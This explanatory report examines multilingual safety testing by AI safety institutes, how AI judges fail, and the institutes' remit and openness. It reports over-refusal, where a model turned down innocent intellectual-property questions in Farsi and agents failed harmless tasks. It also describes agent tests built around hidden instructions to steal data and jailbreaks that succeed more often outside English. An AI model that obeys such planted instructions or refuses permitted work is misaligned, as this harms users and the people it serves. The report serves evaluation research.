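The network then tested AI agents in English and eight other languages, including Hindi. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, all about fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not harm anyone.

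Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group tested carelessness, such as when a user asks the agent to post a list of messages without noticing that one contains a password.

A larger closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight one passed 23%. Across languages, the larger model's pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% and the smaller one's from 14% to 35%. The larger model had an advantage in English, but the smaller one did not.

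These scores are much lower than those in the chatbot test, but not every failure meant that an agent did harm. Agents could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

### Why safeguards are weaker in some languages

A model learns languages from its training text, and far more text exists in English than in Telugu. Developers then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, again mostly with English examples. This training carries over only partly to other languages. The model may understand a request in Telugu well enough to answer it without recognising that it is similar to the English requests it learned to refuse.

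French and Telugu fit this explanation. French makes up 4.3% of the pages in a large web collection that developers often use for training, and both models were almost as safe in French as in English. None of the large models officially supported Telugu. Japanese fits less well. Developers have plenty of Japanese text, but jailbreaks succeeded far more often in Japanese than in English.

Translation caused some of the differences. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", so the request was more innocent. Laws also vary by place. The Cantonese reviewer judged answers by Canadian law and pointed out that T.S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, so a request for one of his poems was no longer a test of piracy.

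More recent evidence also suggests that developers have not solved the problem. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build frontier models, reports that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little data and in prompts that mix languages. The brief cites the network's ten-language test, so it is only partly independent evidence, but companies have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own products.

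### Why automated judges miss bad answers

An AI judge saves testers from reading thousands of answers, but it is also a language model and may understand a language as poorly as the model it grades.

In the Farsi test, the judge often missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal rude, and the models tended to give reasons before refusing. The judge also accepted a ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition when he had a Western name, but rejected the same scenario in Farsi with an Afghan name. Across languages, its most common mistake was approving answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

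In the Japanese results, on 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, human reviewers rejected 81 answers from one model and 30 from the other. The judge accepted 59 of those 111 rejected answers. An institute relying on the judge would have reported that about 90% of the weaker model's answers were acceptable, instead of 80%.

The Japanese reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often. In the agent test, the organisers kept those verdicts separate. One judge disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Judging an agent's actions is also harder than judging a chatbot's answer, so the change in method cannot explain the whole increase.

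Automated testing is therefore least reliable in some of the languages for which institutes have the fewest human reviewers. Canada's institute used one native speaker to review the Telugu answers, although tens of millions of people in India speak the language. India's government wants benchmarks that suit Indian conditions, and it could supply more reviewers by joining these tests.

### When a new language widens access and misuse

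Making a model work in another language helps people who could not use it before, but can also help people who want to misuse it. Suppose a model understands 40% of requests in a language, helps with every harmless request it understands, and refuses 60% of the harmful ones it understands. It would help with 40% of all harmless requests and 16% of all harmful ones.

If the developer raises the share of requests the model understands to 90% and doesn't change the safeguards, the model helps with 90% of harmless requests and 36% of harmful ones. To keep the second figure at 16%, the model would have to refuse about 82% of the harmful requests it understands.

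A test that measures only safety could mislead a government. The Telugu reviewer noted that many answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. A model that answered this way would look safe but be useless to a clinic. Too much caution also reduces access. In Farsi, one model often refused innocent questions about intellectual property.

An institute could use the same translated test to measure how often a model helps with harmless requests and how often it helps with harmful ones. It should report the two rates separately, because a combined score doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from an incompetent one. The agent test had this problem, since an agent could fail a task either by following a criminal's instructions or by being unable to send an email.

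Even an institute that cares only about severe risks has a reason to test in many languages. Attackers can choose their language, so a weak safeguard in Kiswahili could endanger people who don't speak it. Britain helped lead the ten-language exercise with Japan and Singapore, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

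### Should the institutes test for everyday harms?

Critics have argued since the institutes' first year that testing a model by itself misses much of the harm it can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which draws on conversations with dozens of experts, gives three reasons. Developers can game a test by training on its questions, and existing tests are especially poor at detecting effects on minorities. Small changes to a product can also override its safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the next.

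Their most fundamental objection was that safety depends on how people use a product. Testers might find that a model knows a lot about infections, but not whether a tired nurse would notice its mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the British institute to work with sector regulators and study real uses, such as an AI tool the government was trying out on its own staff. It also wanted the institute and regulators to have the power to block unsafe products.

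The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different concern when the British institute changed its name in 2025. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the British institute, which had a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, might investigate the risks of military AI. But Khlaaf feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would make AI look ready for military use when it was not, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. Khlaaf's statement did not mention bias, so it supports stricter security testing more than a wider remit.

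Defenders of a narrow remit say that experts on advanced models are scarce and the models change quickly. Araujo and colleagues argue that sector agencies are better placed to deal with AI's effects in their own sectors, while the most advanced models need a dedicated body. They add that a shared technical focus helps institutes in different countries cooperate. But they suggest that an institute could answer its critics by publishing a ranked list of its priorities and explaining the ranking.

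The British government's policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators fits this defence. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the institute adds to those regulators' work by studying models before companies release them.

The defenders are right that a specialist in biological weapons is the wrong person to decide whether hiring software treats applicants fairly, because that takes knowledge of employment law and of how firms hire. But their argument works only if the other regulators can do the job.

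### Do the other regulators have the means?

British regulators have broad legal duties but seem to lack the money and expertise to apply them to AI. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). In February 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that regulators needed more funding and closer cooperation. A witness had told Parliament in October 2025 of "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing", according to the UK Parliament record.

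Unlike regulators, the Joint Committee on Human Rights does not stand to gain by asking for more money. In September 2026, it concluded that the existing framework was ill-equipped to prevent or respond to AI's threats to human rights. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a new law and a single AI regulator.

A single regulator could follow a problem from the company that trained a model to the employer that used it. But it would know less about hospitals than a health regulator does, and it would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and AI could raise the cost.

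Independent checks by private firms do not yet fill the gap either. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that there is limited evidence that current AI assurance methods work, and that many organisations still assess themselves.

So Britain moved bias out of its institute's remit before other bodies were clearly able to deal with it. Without taking the job back, the institute could lend regulators a few testers and adapt its software for them. The equality regulator would decide what counts as unfair treatment, and the testers would work out how to measure it. Staff would have less time for severe risks, but they would lose far less of it than if the institute had to check every hiring tool itself.

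### Who has a say in the tests?

Companies and researchers have the most influence over what institutes test. The major AI companies joined the American institute's consortium, and by February 2024 the British institute had 22 partner organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Australia used researchers from its national science agency for the ten-language exercise.

The people AI might harm have much less influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. It concludes that affected communities had little part in designing or running evaluations, and that existing tests seemed to suit companies and academics better than the public. It suggests that governments could require public participation.

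Some institutes have tried to involve more people. In late 2024, Singapore's media authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a challenge for participants to find failures in AI models across the languages and cultures of Asia and the Pacific, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the agent test, while most of the others came from existing English benchmarks.

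The American standards agency invites public comments on its draft guides. Anyone can reply, but a company with specialist staff will find it much easier than a group of rejected job applicants. By the time the agency asks for comments, officials have already chosen the risk and drafted the method. An institute could instead pay nurses, farmers or job seekers to describe what has gone wrong when they used AI, then base its test questions on their answers.

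### How much do the institutes publish?

Outsiders can learn a lot about how the institutes test, but much less about what they found:

| Body | What it publishes | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | Results for some named models, testing software, incident reports | Some results from before release, and details that would help attackers |
| American testing office | Guidance, and earlier assessments of named Chinese models | New findings about models, since it stopped publishing them in 2026 |
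| EU's AI Office | Rules and guidance | It had announced no evaluation of a model by early December 2026 |
| Singapore's institute and media authority | Testing software, test questions, lessons from pilots | Failure rates for the products in its assurance pilot |
| Japan's institute | Guides, testing software, a status report, Japanese results from the network's tests | Which model got which score in those tests |
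| International network | Detailed methods and results by language | Which model got which score |

Britain's institute has become more open about its testing. In 2024 it would not name the models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (2024). It has since published detailed results for several named models.

The network has been less open about models than about methods. It named the two models in the ten-language test but did not say which scores belonged to which, and it did not name the models in the agent test. Members wanted to improve their methods, and a public ranking based on one run could have been unfair to a developer.

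But the two models' Kiswahili scores differed by as much as 31 points in some categories, and a clinic in Kenya choosing between them could not find out which was safer. Anybody could download both models, so the network did not need to keep the scores anonymous to protect its access. It could have named the models and warned readers how uncertain the results were.
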